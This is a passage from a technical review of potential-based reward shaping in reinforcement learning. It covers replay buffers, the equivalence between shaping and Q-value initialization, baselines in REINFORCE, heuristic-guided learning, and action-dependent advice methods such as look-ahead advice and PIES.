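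Bahrpeyma argues that invariance in the original task does not follow automatically when the potential is computed from the agent's own value estimates or policy. The added reward then depends on the state of the learner as well as the state of the environment. The cancellation along each run still holds, but standard results about learning algorithms may not apply, since they usually assume a fixed reward function.

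### Reusing stored experience

Many algorithms train repeatedly on past moves stored in a replay buffer. If the potential has changed since the agent made a move, the implementer must choose which version to use for the stored reward.

The program can store both potentials with each move and never update them. This preserves the original cancellation, but a training batch then mixes rewards from many versions of the potential. Alternatively, the program can recompute both terms with the current potential $\Phi_m$, so that every stored move has the shaping reward $\gamma\Phi_m(s')-\Phi_m(s)$. The theorem for fixed potentials covers that reward until the next update changes it.

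Recomputing only one term breaks the guarantee. Suppose the buffer contains visits to the centre from when its potential was 50, and the potential is now 80. If the program updates the arrival term but keeps the old departure term, entering adds 79.2 to the reward and leaving subtracts 50 a step later, or 49.5 when discounted to the time of entry. Each stored visit then has the same effect as a plain bonus of 29.7 per entry, about fifteen times the threshold at which looping yields more reward than reaching the goal.

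This mistake can be hard to rule out from a published description. Bahrpeyma discusses a 2026 preprint by Müller and Kudenko in which a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, compares pairs of runs, and the program learns a potential from the model's choices. The program periodically retrains the potential and recomputes the stored rewards. Müller and Kudenko rely on the 2012 theorem for their guarantee, but Bahrpeyma could not determine whether they recompute one term or both. Recomputing one would break the cancellation, and recomputing both would give a series of fixed-potential problems, which the 2012 theorem does not cover. Bahrpeyma therefore treats their claim as unverified.

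Holding the potential fixed for a stretch of training and emptying the buffer before each update to the potential can limit the problem, but this discards usable data. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing these choices. Algorithms such as REINFORCE, which train only on fresh episodes, avoid the storage problem, but their rewards still change whenever the potential does.

### Reaching the best policy is a separate matter

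The theorem compares policies by their returns. It does not cover whether an algorithm will find the best policy or how many episodes that would take. Tabular Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the rewards are bounded and the step size falls at a suitable rate. But training runs are finite, and most use neural networks, for which this convergence result does not hold.

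Devlin and Kudenko explain that when several agents learn together, potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. But shaping also affects what the agents explore, so they may settle on a different equilibrium than they would without it.

A bad potential can greatly slow a single agent's learning. In the five-by-five grid, a designer could give the highest potential to the bottom left corner, where the agent starts, and set it to zero wherever an episode ends. This potential satisfies every condition of the theorem, so the shortest route to the goal is still the best policy. But the agent may stay close to the start throughout training, because each move away from the corner brings an immediate penalty and each move back brings a reward.

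## Why a valid potential may not speed learning

For an agent that keeps a table of action values, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the table with different values. A potential can therefore meet every condition of the theorem that shaping preserves the best policies and still fail to speed up learning, or slow it down.

### Shaping and starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping reward in addition to the primary reward, and the other receives only the primary reward but starts with Q-values that are higher by $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$.

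Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $\alpha=0.5$, and the shaped agent's table starts at zero. Both agents move from a square with a potential of 40 to one with a potential of 60, and the primary reward is zero. The shaped agent receives a reward of $0.9\times60-40=14$, so its entry rises from 0 to 7. The other agent receives no reward, but its entries start at 40 for the first square and 60 for the next. Its new estimate for the first square is $0.9\times60=54$, so that entry rises from 40 to 47, which is also an increase of 7.

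The match continues through every later update. Write $Q$ for the shaped agent's table and suppose the other table equals $Q+\Phi$. The gap between the second agent's newer estimate and its old entry is

$$r+\gamma\max_b\left[Q(s',b)+\Phi(s')\right]-\left[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\right]=r+\left[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\right]+\gamma\max_bQ(s',b)-Q(s,a).$$

The right-hand side is the same gap for the shaped agent. If the tables differ by $\Phi$ before an update, they still differ by $\Phi$ after it.

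Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, the differences between action values are the same in both tables. Any exploration rule that uses only these differences gives both agents the same action probabilities, so their training runs follow the same distribution. Such rules include greedy choice, $\varepsilon$-greedy and softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to an exponential of its value. They do not include a rule that chooses actions in direct proportion to their values. With values of 2 and 1, that rule picks the better action two thirds of the time, but after adding 10 to both, it does so only 52 percent of the time. According to Wiewiora, the result extends to Sarsa and to versions of these algorithms that pass part of each update back to earlier steps.

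Potentials can still be useful despite this equivalence, because starting values can matter a great deal. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose values start too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. If the values start too high and the environment is deterministic, the time is only polynomial, because the agent keeps preferring actions it has not tried. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites the analysis by Dann and colleagues for a similar conclusion about $\varepsilon$-greedy: learning efficiency depends on how optimistic the starting values are compared with the potential, and the potential has no direct effect.

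The equivalence needs a table and a fixed potential. If the potential changes during training, no choice of starting values reproduces its effect. A neural network causes two further difficulties. A designer can write $\Phi(s)$ into a table entry by entry, but cannot simply choose network weights that make every output start at $\Phi(s)$. And each update to a network changes its outputs for many states at once, by amounts that depend on the current weights, so two networks that start exactly $\Phi$ apart will generally not stay that way. (They do if the program computes action values as a fixed $\Phi(s)$ plus the network's output.)

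Wiewiora left continuous states as an open question and suggested that shaping might help an agent with a limited representation of its state. For example, if the representation treats several squares as one, they must all have the same starting value, but the shaping reward can still differ between them.

### Offset and scale

A natural potential for reaching a goal is minus the distance to it. Suppose an agent is 100 steps away and $\gamma=0.99$. If it steps further away, its shaping reward is

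$$0.99\times(-101)-(-100)=+0.01.$$

The agent earns a small positive reward for moving in the wrong direction. Adding a constant to every potential leaves the ranking of states alone but changes these rewards:

| Potential | Step closer | Bump into a wall | Step away |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $-$distance | 1.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| $100-$distance | 0.99 | 0.00 | $-0.99$ |
| $200-$distance | $-0.01$ | $-1.00$ | $-1.99$ |

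A step closer always earns 1.98 more than a step away, but an agent whose table starts at zero cannot compare actions it has not tried. With the first potential, whichever action it tries first rises above zero, even if that action is bumping into a wall, and the agent then relies on random exploration to find anything better. This potential is equivalent to starting the entries at $-100$ in a task where no return is below zero. With the third potential, even a step closer lowers an action's value below zero, so the agent tries all four actions before repeating the best one. Only the second potential gives a step closer a positive reward and a step away a negative one.

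Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a general condition. If every entry starts at $Q_{\text{init}}$, the first update to an entry raises it when

$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)>(1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}}.$$

This inequality should hold for moves to a state with a higher potential and for no others. Whether it does depends on the primary reward and the starting values as well as the potential.

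Even a perfect potential can fail to speed learning. Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal state values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal. The best action in each state then has a total reward of exactly zero and every other action has a negative one, so the agent should recognize a good move at once. But when the Q-table started at 1 or $-1$, the agent did not converge within 100,000 steps. At $-1$, a poor action's first update can lift its value above those of untried actions, and the agent keeps choosing it. At 1, every update lowers the entry, so the agent has to try each action repeatedly. When the table started at zero, the agent learned quickly, but its performance took much longer to settle because the best action looked no better than an untried one. Starting at $-0.01$ removed that problem.

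Their remedy is to shift the potential instead of the starting values, which are difficult to control in a neural network. They add $b/(\gamma-1)$ to the potential of every state except where an episode ends. This adds $b$ to every reward except the last. The right shift is

$$b=(1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}}-r_{\text{step}},$$

where $r_{\text{step}}$ is the usual primary reward for a step. If each step costs 1 and the table starts at zero, then $b=1$, and the shift cancels the cost.

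The shift corrects for the primary reward and the starting values, but the potential itself can also give the shaping reward the wrong sign, as the negative distance did. Müller and Kudenko therefore used exponential potentials, scaling each heuristic to run from 0 to 1 and raising 32 to that power. With these potentials, any fall in the heuristic brings a penalty, and a rise brings a reward if it exceeds a threshold that is the same in every state, about 0.015 when $\gamma=0.95$.

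A potential must be zero at the end of the episode, which limits how large it can usefully be before then. With the second potential in the table above, a square next to the goal has a potential of 99, so the final step gets a shaping reward of -99. A primary reward of 100 at the goal outweighs this, but with a primary reward of 1, the agent's first success lowers the table entry for the move that achieved it. For a task with a reward of 1 at the goal, zero elsewhere and a table that starts at zero, Müller and Kudenko's conditions require every potential to lie between 0 and 1. Potentials outside that range don't change the best policy, but they can make the agent favor worse moves early in learning.

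Müller and Kudenko then tested the shift on a grid with $\gamma=0.95$ and starting values of $-1$, 0 and 1. The potential was based on the distance to the goal, which is a perfect guide on an open grid. With a reward of 1 at the goal, only the shift that matched the starting value led to the best policy within 250,000 steps, even though the shifts for the three starting values differed by just 0.05.

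With a reward of $-1$ per step, again only the matching shift helped, but some of the five runs learned very quickly while others failed to learn. A shift of about 1 lowers the potentials by about 20, so an agent that runs out of time in a state with a strongly negative potential gets a large positive reward when the potential returns to zero. The theorem requires this final reward, but in some runs it led the agent to keep returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

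Two further tests used DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, with ten runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 per step for up to 500 steps. The potential increased as the pole got closer to vertical. When $b$ was zero or negative, the agent learned faster and found a better policy than without shaping, but when $b$ was positive, its performance stayed close to zero.

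In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach the hilltop. Each step gives a reward of −1, episodes last at most 200 steps, and the potential was based on the car's speed. Speed is an imperfect guide because the car has to slow down each time it changes direction. Müller and Kudenko compared several shifts and an agent without shaping, and only shifts of 0 and 1 produced policies that reliably solved the task. The shift of 1, which cancels the penalty per step, gave the best results.

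These experiments are evidence that a state potential can speed learning considerably. They also show that a comparison using the same heuristic with a different constant could easily lead to the opposite conclusion.

### Policy gradients and the baseline

REINFORCE has no starting values to change, but potential-based shaping has a similarly simple effect on it. REINFORCE multiplies each direction $\psi_t$ by the return from step $t$ onward. With a potential of zero at the end of the episode, shaping changes that return to

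$$G_t^{\text{shaped}}=G_t-\Phi(S_t).$$

The update is therefore

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{shaped}}=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left[G_t-\Phi(S_t)\right]\psi_t.$$

Adding potential-based shaping to REINFORCE is equivalent to using $\Phi$ as a baseline, which leaves the expected update unchanged. Gupta and colleagues proved this in the BARFI paper, and also proved that shaping can increase the update's variance (both in Property 1).

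Their proof first allows any constant potential at the end of an episode and then sets it to zero. Zero matters because, as in the two corridors, discounting makes the effect of a nonzero constant depend on how long the episode lasts. If the agent's actions influence that length, the added term is no longer a baseline.

A minimal example has one state, two equally likely actions and one-step episodes. The first action has a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. If a single policy parameter sets the probability of the first action through a logistic function, $\psi$ is $0.5$ for the first action and $-0.5$ for the second.

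| Potential | Update after first action | Update after second action | Mean | Variance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (no shaping) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | $-1.00$ | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.5625 |

The mean update is 0.25 for any potential. With a potential of 0.5, the average reward, both actions produce the same update, so there is no noise. With a potential of 3, the update after the better action makes that action less likely, and only the larger opposite update after the worse action brings the mean back to 0.25. The variance is then 25 times what it is without shaping, so the agent needs 25 times as many episodes to estimate the mean update equally well.

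The variance here is $(\Phi-0.5)^2/4$, so any potential between 0 and 1 reduces it and any potential outside that range increases it. Gupta and colleagues show that in a single-step problem, a positive potential always increases the variance if it is more than twice the reward of every action.

A valid potential can easily fail to speed learning when a designer uses the optimal state values as the potential and the policy is still poor. On the five-by-five grid with $\gamma=0.9$, the optimal value of the start is about 48, but an untrained agent almost always fails and gets a return of zero. Without shaping, those failures leave the policy unchanged, but with shaping, each one changes it by $-48\psi_0$ for the first move and by similar amounts for later ones. These changes average to zero over the agent's possible actions, so they move its parameters at random.

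The cancellation also explains why rewarding every step toward the goal may not teach REINFORCE to approach the goal. The agent gets the reward for a step immediately, but later shaping rewards offset it. REINFORCE credits each action with all the rewards that follow it, so it counts both the immediate reward and the later offset.

For a given policy, the expected update is the same with or without the potential. But after one noisy update, a run with the potential and a run without it usually have different policies, and from then on their expected updates can differ. A potential close to the typical return can therefore speed learning by reducing noise, but a learned baseline could do the same.

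### A score of zero in MountainCar

Gupta and colleagues tested shaping on a MountainCar task with a reward of 1 at the hilltop and zero elsewhere, using the car's absolute velocity as the potential. The score was 0.00, so the car essentially never reached the top. (Their other shaping results use heuristics that depend on the action, which the theorem for state potentials does not cover.)

Gupta and colleagues do not report a run on the primary reward alone, so their result cannot show whether shaping harmed the agent or merely failed to help it. Property 1 makes it plausible that shaping merely failed to help REINFORCE. Without shaping, an agent that never reaches the top has an expected update of zero, and shaping can only add noise. But Gupta and colleagues also used an actor-critic method in their comparisons, and Property 1 does not cover a learned critic.

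Adding the same velocity directly to the reward gave a score of 0.63. The heuristic therefore contained useful information, which the agent could use when the bonuses did not cancel.

Müller and Kudenko's success with a speed-based potential does not contradict this result. They used Q-learning with a neural network instead of a policy gradient, penalized the agent for every step, and scaled and shifted the potential. Nobody has yet varied these choices one at a time to show which made the difference.

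### What changes with a critic

Most current policy-gradient methods use a critic $V$ to judge each step by

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(S_{t+1})-V(S_t).$$

Adding a shaping reward to $r_t$ gives the same $\delta_t$ as replacing the critic $V$ with $V+\Phi$. If $V$ starts at zero, the potential acts as the initial critic and affects the policy from the first step. On the five-by-five grid with $\gamma=0.99$ and minus the distance to the goal as the potential, moving toward the goal from the start gives $\delta=1.07$ and bumping into the edge gives $\delta=0.08$, so the update favours the useful move before the agent has reached the goal.

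This breaks the exact neutrality of Property 1, because the method no longer counts all the later shaping rewards that would cancel the first one. Once the critic has learned the correct values for the shaped rewards, it equals $V^\pi-\Phi$, so the potential cancels again and $\delta_t$ is the same as a correct critic would give without shaping. In this setting, shaping affects the expected update only while the critic is wrong, much as starting values affect Q-learning.

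Generalized advantage estimation, a common way to train the policy in actor-critic methods, combines these one-step estimates:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the estimate relies on observed rewards instead of the critic. With a fixed critic, shaping adds

$$-\Phi(S_t)+(1-\lambda)\,\gamma\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\Phi(S_{t+l+1}).$$

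The first term is a baseline, so it does not change the expected update. The second generally does, because it depends on which states the agent reaches after its action. This second term disappears at $\lambda=1$, where the estimate uses the full return.

While the critic is still learning, the potential can guide or misguide the policy, depending on how good it is. Training programs also often normalize rewards by their recent spread. If the scale changes between the agent's arrival in a state and its departure, the state's two potential terms no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma treats the guarantees of potential-based shaping as conditional when training involves a learned critic or reward normalization.

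### Using a heuristic to shorten the horizon

If a potential equals the optimal state values, the agent could act correctly by looking one step ahead. Standard shaping does not reduce learning to this one-step problem, because the algorithm keeps the same discount factor and still estimates the long-term effects of each action.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called HuRL that changes the discount factor together with the reward. Given a heuristic $h(s)$, a guess at the optimal value of each state, the agent trains on

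$$\tilde r=r+(1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,h(s'),\qquad \tilde\gamma=\lambda\gamma.$$

This is the original problem when $\lambda=1$, while at $\lambda=0$ the agent considers only the next reward and the heuristic's value for the next state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the discount factor falls to about 0.94, so a common measure of the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, drops from 100 steps to about 17. The added reward has the same form as the second term in the advantage estimate above. HuRL thus keeps, by design, an effect that fades as the critic improves in an actor-critic method with shaping.

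The cost is bias, because the agent now partly pursues the heuristic. Cheng and colleagues proved that the bias is zero if $h$ equals the optimal values. If $h$ is within $\epsilon$ of them everywhere, apart from a constant offset, the bias is at most

$$\frac{(1-\lambda\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon.$$

For the numbers above, this worst-case bound is about $35\epsilon$, so large errors in the heuristic could be harmful. HuRL therefore raises $\lambda$ toward 1 during training to gradually remove the heuristic's influence.

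A heuristic can be far from the optimal values and still be useful. In a chain of ten states, Cheng and colleagues halved the discount factor from 0.9 and found that the best policy without a heuristic became short-sighted. They then tried two heuristics, the value of each state under a random policy and its value under the short-sighted policy. The random policy did worse from the starting state, but its values followed the same trend across the chain as the optimal values. Using them as the heuristic restored the best policy, whereas using the short-sighted policy's values did not.

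Cheng and colleagues also compared HuRL with ordinary shaping on simulated robots, using soft actor-critic (SAC) as the learning algorithm and 30 runs per method. In one task, an arm had to reach a target and received $-1$ at every step until it did. The heuristic mainly used the distance between the arm's tip and the target. SAC performed poorly with and without shaping, while HuRL reached the best performance much faster.

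In four tasks with dense rewards, Cheng and colleagues learned the heuristic from stored data. HuRL again learned faster overall, although the gain was small for the simulated cheetah and it may have settled on a worse policy for the swimmer. SAC did worse overall with potential-based shaping than with the original reward. They say this is because shaping changes the scale of the rewards and values, to which SAC is very sensitive, and because it gives SAC no indication that it can use a shorter horizon.

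A further test on the hopper robot supports the explanation based on the horizon. With the same heuristic, performance was best when $\lambda$ was about 0.95 and dropped when $\lambda$ went above 0.98. The comparison with shaping is less conclusive, because Cheng and colleagues tuned SAC's settings for the original reward and then HuRL's schedule for $\lambda$, but describe no similar tuning of the potential's scale or offset. Müller and Kudenko's results suggest that such tuning could have mattered.

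Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, a separate group from the BARFI team, proved that approximate knowledge of the optimal values can reduce the number of samples an agent needs. They started from UCBVI, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Their version receives an estimate $\tilde V$ of the optimal values $V^*$ and a factor $\beta$ such that

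$$V^*(s)\le\beta\,\tilde V(s)\quad\text{for every state }s.$$

The algorithm uses the estimate to scale the exploration bonus, so it explores unpromising states less. It also caps each learned state value at $\beta\tilde V(s)$. If the agent already knows a route worth 5 and the cap for every state to its left is 2, it can ignore those states without exploring them. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, a good estimate can rule out half the states this way.

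Gupta, Zhai and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total return the agent loses compared with the best policy. In their bound, the part that grows with the square root of the number of episodes depends only on the states the estimate could not rule out. The part due to the other states grows logarithmically, which is much slower.

The algorithm uses the heuristic directly to decide what to explore and never adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, so the proof does not apply to potential-based shaping. The algorithm also needs the inequality above to hold, although the paper describes a way to find a suitable $\beta$ during training. If the cap is too low along the best route, the agent may wrongly rule that route out.

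## Why shaping with advice about actions can reverse the advice

Many heuristics recommend an action. For example, someone who knows how to balance a pole on a cart might advise the agent to push the cart the way the pole is leaning. A potential over states can express this advice only indirectly, by giving higher values to the states that good pushes lead to, so the designer has to know where each push leads. A potential over pairs of states and actions can express the advice directly, but if nothing else in the learning algorithm changes, it can train the agent to avoid the actions the designer recommended.

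### The direct extension

Gupta and colleagues tested this idea alongside BARFI. They used the auxiliary reward itself as the potential, so the agent trained on

$$\tilde r=r_p(s,a)+\gamma\,r_{\text{aux}}(s',a')-r_{\text{aux}}(s,a),$$

where $a'$ is the action the agent takes in the next state $s'$.

The added terms cancel along an episode, as they do with state potentials. If $r_{\text{aux}}$ counts as zero once the episode is over, the return from step $t$ is

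$$\tilde G_t=G_t-r_{\text{aux}}(S_t,A_t).$$

The leftover term depends on the action here, whereas with a state potential it was a baseline. Shaping lowers an action's return more when the action's auxiliary reward is higher, so REINFORCE makes that action less likely.

In CartPole, Gupta and colleagues took their advice from a simple controller they had tuned to balance the pole for the maximum score. The auxiliary reward was $+5$ when the agent's push agreed with the controller and $-1$ when it did not. Shaping therefore lowers the return of the advised push by 5 and raises the return of the other push by 1, which favours the wrong push by 6. The agent earns 1 for each step the pole stays up, so, ignoring discounting, the advised push looks better only if it keeps the pole up for more than six extra steps. An untrained agent will rarely gain that much from a single push, because its next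 few pushes are likely to undo the benefit.

The agent does receive the bonus for following the advice, but one step too early. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and the agent agrees with the controller at steps $t-1$ and $t+1$. Its choice at step $t$ then affects two shaping rewards:

| Choice at step $t$ | Shaping reward at step $t-1$ | Shaping reward at step $t$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agree | $-0.05$ | $-0.05$ |
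| Disagree | $-5.99$ | $5.95$ |

Disagreeing lowers the reward at step $t-1$ by 5.94 and raises the reward at step $t$ by 6. These amounts are equal after discounting, so the agent gains nothing over the whole episode by disagreeing, except at the first action, which has no earlier step. But REINFORCE credits an action only with the rewards from its own step onward. That is normally sound, because an action cannot affect earlier rewards. Here the reward at step $t-1$ depends on the action at step $t$, so REINFORCE includes the gain but not the loss. Actor-critic methods and Q-learning have the same problem, since they also evaluate an action by what follows it.

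### Scores of 9 and 500

The shaped agent scored 8.98 out of a possible 500 with the good advice. It scored 500 when the advice was reversed, so that agreeing with the controller gave a reward of $-5$ and disagreeing gave $+1$.

The formulas predict both results, because shaping turns a reward for agreeing with the controller into a penalty, and a penalty into a reward. An agent trained on the plain sum of the primary reward and the reversed advice scored 9.04, nearly the same as the shaped agent with good advice, so both had probably learned to oppose the controller.

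Gupta and colleagues give a different explanation. An agent that follows the advice at two steps in a row receives $\gamma r-r$, which is negative when $\gamma$ is below 1. They suggest that this may deter the agent from good actions, depending on the size of the two rewards. In CartPole with $\gamma=0.99$, this is $-0.05$ per step, while the agent earns 1 per step for keeping the pole up. That seems too small to make the pole fall after nine steps, whereas a gap of 6 is large enough. The telescoping account follows from the formulas, but Gupta and colleagues did not run an experiment to distinguish it from their own. Setting $\gamma=1$ would distinguish them, since $\gamma r-r$ would be zero but the gap would still be 6.

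In MountainCar, the advice was to push in the direction the car was already moving, which adds energy on every swing and is known to work well. The agent received an auxiliary reward of 1 for following this advice, but with shaping it scored 0.00. One reason is that no action can improve the primary return by more than 1, and shaping lowers the return of the advised action by exactly 1. Pushing against the motion therefore always looks at least as good to the agent, and a car that keeps braking never leaves the valley. This result is weaker evidence than the CartPole scores, because shaping with a potential over states also scored 0.00 on MountainCar.

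The 1999 theorem does not cover these tests, so they show that one extension fails but do not contradict the original guarantee. Gupta and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to the reward's dependence on actions. They say they used the direct extension because there is no prescribed way to design potential-based shaping for rewards that depend on actions. But two methods had existed for twenty years.

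### Look-ahead and look-back advice

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended potential-based shaping to potentials $\Phi(s,a)$ that depend on the action. Their look-ahead advice uses the same kind of shaping reward as the direct extension, $\gamma\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a)$, but it also changes how the agent chooses. Since shaping lowers each action value by $\Phi(s,a)$, the agent adds that amount back before comparing actions:

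$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\left[Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a)+\Phi(s,a)\right].$$

In CartPole, this would add 5 to the value of the advised push and subtract 1 from the value of the other, which removes the gap of 6.

As with state potentials, shaping an agent that keeps a table of action values has the same effect on learning as starting the table at the potential. But the starting values now vary between the actions in a state, so the agent follows the advice at first and drops it wherever experience shows that another action is better.

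Look-back advice compares the current action with the previous one:

$$F_t=\Phi(s_t,a_t)-\gamma^{-1}\,\Phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

The agent receives the bonus as soon as it takes the advised action and loses it one step later. From step $t$ onward, the shaping rewards add up to $-\gamma^{-1}\Phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, provided the program also subtracts the last bonus when the episode ends. This sum depends only on the previous step, so it is the same for every action available at step $t$, and the agent can choose by its learned values without correcting them. However, the reward now depends on the previous state and action, which the current state does not record. The agent's table can only learn an average over the previous steps that led to each state, and that average drifts as the policy changes. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues write in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based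 Advice* (2015) that the 2003 paper supplied a theoretical framework only for the look-ahead version.

Neither look-ahead nor look-back advice helps REINFORCE much. The natural correction for look-ahead advice is to add $r_{\text{aux}}(S_t,A_t)$ back to the return, which restores the unshaped update exactly. The term left over from look-back advice is a baseline, which doesn't change the expected update.

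### Learning a potential that reproduces the advice

Using advice as a potential can also cancel the encouragement an expert meant to give. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and sets its potential to 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second, and the agent takes it again there, the undiscounted shaping reward is $1-1=0$, so the agent gets no encouragement in the first state.

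They wanted the expert to write the reward directly and the program to find a potential that produces it. If the advice is a reward $R^\dagger(s,a)$, the potential should satisfy

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a)=R^\dagger(s,a),$$

which rearranges to

$$\Phi(s,a)=-R^\dagger(s,a)+\gamma\,\Phi(s',a').$$

This is the equation for the action values of an agent whose reward is $-R^\dagger$. The program can therefore learn $\Phi$ in a second table, just as it learns $Q$, and use each new estimate as the current potential. Suppose the agent always follows advice worth 1 per step and $\gamma=0.9$. The potential settles at $-10$, so the shaping reward is $0.9\times(-10)+10=1$, as the expert intended, whereas the direct extension would give $0.9-1=-0.1$.

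Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that this method, which they call dynamic potential-based advice, shifts the action values only by the potential's initial value, $\Phi_0(s,a)$. By that argument, if the second table starts at zero, the agent would not need to correct the action values when choosing an action.

The first test of the learned potential used a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and an advice reward of 1 for every move right or down. When this reward was added directly, the agent got worse over 100 episodes because it found ways to collect the reward without reaching the goal. With the learned potential, the agent reached the goal much sooner than an agent without advice.

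The second test was a version of the cart-pole task with episodes of up to 10,000 steps and a penalty for dropping the pole. The advice was a reward of 0.1 for pushing the cart the way the pole leaned. Harutyunyan and colleagues ran each method 50 times. They tested each with the discount factor that suited it best and with 0.8, the best value for the agent without advice. The table shows the average number of steps per episode in the last tenth of training.

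| Method | Best $\gamma$ for the method | $\gamma=0.8$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| No advice | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Advice added directly | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used as the potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| State potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Learned potential | 9,982 | 8,662 |

The learned potential came first in both columns. Its best discount factor was 0.4, far below the 0.99 that suited the other three kinds of added reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that a low discount factor makes the potential more stable to learn, and that the agent needs to look ahead less when its shaped rewards are informative.

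Using the advice itself as the potential is close to look-ahead advice and to what Gupta and colleagues did eight years later. The agent shaped this way scored 8,618, but only 80 after the discount factor changed. Harutyunyan and colleagues do not say whether this agent added the potential back when choosing actions. If it did not, the reversal could explain the drop. Shaping would lower the value of each advised push by 0.1. If the penalty for a fall is 1, then with $\gamma=0.8$ this reduction outweighs the penalty for any fall more than ten steps away, so the agent would ignore the advice until the pole was about to fall. With $\gamma=0.99$, it outweighs the penalty only for falls more than about 230 steps away.

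### The flaw in the guarantee

All of these tests used good advice, so they could not show whether the agent would recover from bad advice. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found that the agent may not. Harutyunyan co-wrote both this paper and the 2015 one.

The mistake is in the size of the shift. The shaping rewards from step $t$ onward sum to $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, the negative of the potential at that step. The initial potential $\Phi_0$ is therefore the right correction only for the first state and action the agent visits, and starting the second table at zero protects the agent only until the potential begins to change.

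The formulas also imply that once the potential has settled, the agent ranks actions just as it would under the naive sum. The second table estimates the future value of the reward $-R^\dagger$, so subtracting it adds the future value of the advice to each action's value. The method makes the shaping reward equal to the advice on average, so the agent is in effect training on the primary reward plus the advice.

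Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the flaw on a grid of four squares, with a reward of 1 at the goal, $\gamma=0.3$ and an expert who gave a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. From a square beside the goal, finishing is worth 1, but stepping back and forth is worth $1/(1-0.3^2)$, or about 1.10, under the naive sum. The agent with the learned potential did not converge to the best policy, even when it started with 30 or 50 percent random actions instead of 10.

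They then corrected the method by having the agent add the current potential $\Phi_t(s,a)$ back before choosing an action. The corrected agent found the best policy despite the bad expert. But when they switched to a good expert, which rewarded moves toward the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

The table of action values lags behind the table of potentials. Good advice consists of positive rewards, and the potential accumulates their negatives, so it keeps falling during training. Suppose the potential of an advised action was $-1$ when the agent last updated that action's value, and has since dropped to $-2$. The learned value contains a bonus of 1 from the older potential, but the correction now subtracts 2, so the advised action looks 1 point worse than it is. The correction removes the bias in the long run, but until then it can reverse good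 advice, much as the direct extension does.

### Keeping the advice out of the reward

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns one table $Q$ from the primary reward and a second table $W$ from the advice. It combines them only when it chooses an action:

$$a=\arg\max_b\left[Q(s,b)+\xi\,W(s,b)\right].$$

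(Their version learns $-W$ and subtracts it, which is equivalent.) The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode, so the advice has no influence after $C$ episodes.

At $\xi=1$ the sum of the two tables estimates each action's value under the naive sum of the rewards, and at $\xi=0$ the agent follows the primary reward alone. PIES thus starts with the naive sum and gradually withdraws the auxiliary part. Fading out a bonus in the reward would be similar, but the agent would have only one table and would have to unlearn the old bonuses stored in it. PIES avoids this because its table for the primary reward never contains any advice.

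Older methods such as heuristically accelerated Q-learning also use a heuristic to bias the choice of action and leave the reward unchanged. Behboudian and colleagues argue that PIES is more general because $W$ includes the long-term effects of following the advice. Including these effects is useful when the expert rewards only a few key moves, since $W$ spreads their value back to the moves that lead up to them. But if the agent can collect an advice reward repeatedly, it will loop to do so while $\xi$ is high.

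On the four-square grid, PIES found the best policy with either expert. The good expert's advice sped up learning only slightly, because an agent without advice solves this grid within a few episodes. Behboudian and colleagues then repeated the 20-by-20 grid and a cart-pole task with episodes of up to 200 steps, using good advice in both. PIES learned faster than both the agent without advice and the corrected version of the learned potential.

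The method depends on choosing $C$ well. If $C$ is too large, the agent spends many episodes following bad advice, and if it is too small, good advice disappears before the agent has used it. On the four-square grid, Behboudian and colleagues tried values of 5, 10, 20 and 50 for each expert, and the best was 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. They could choose this way because they knew how good the advice was or could repeat the experiment to find out, but a designer with an untested heuristic can't do either.

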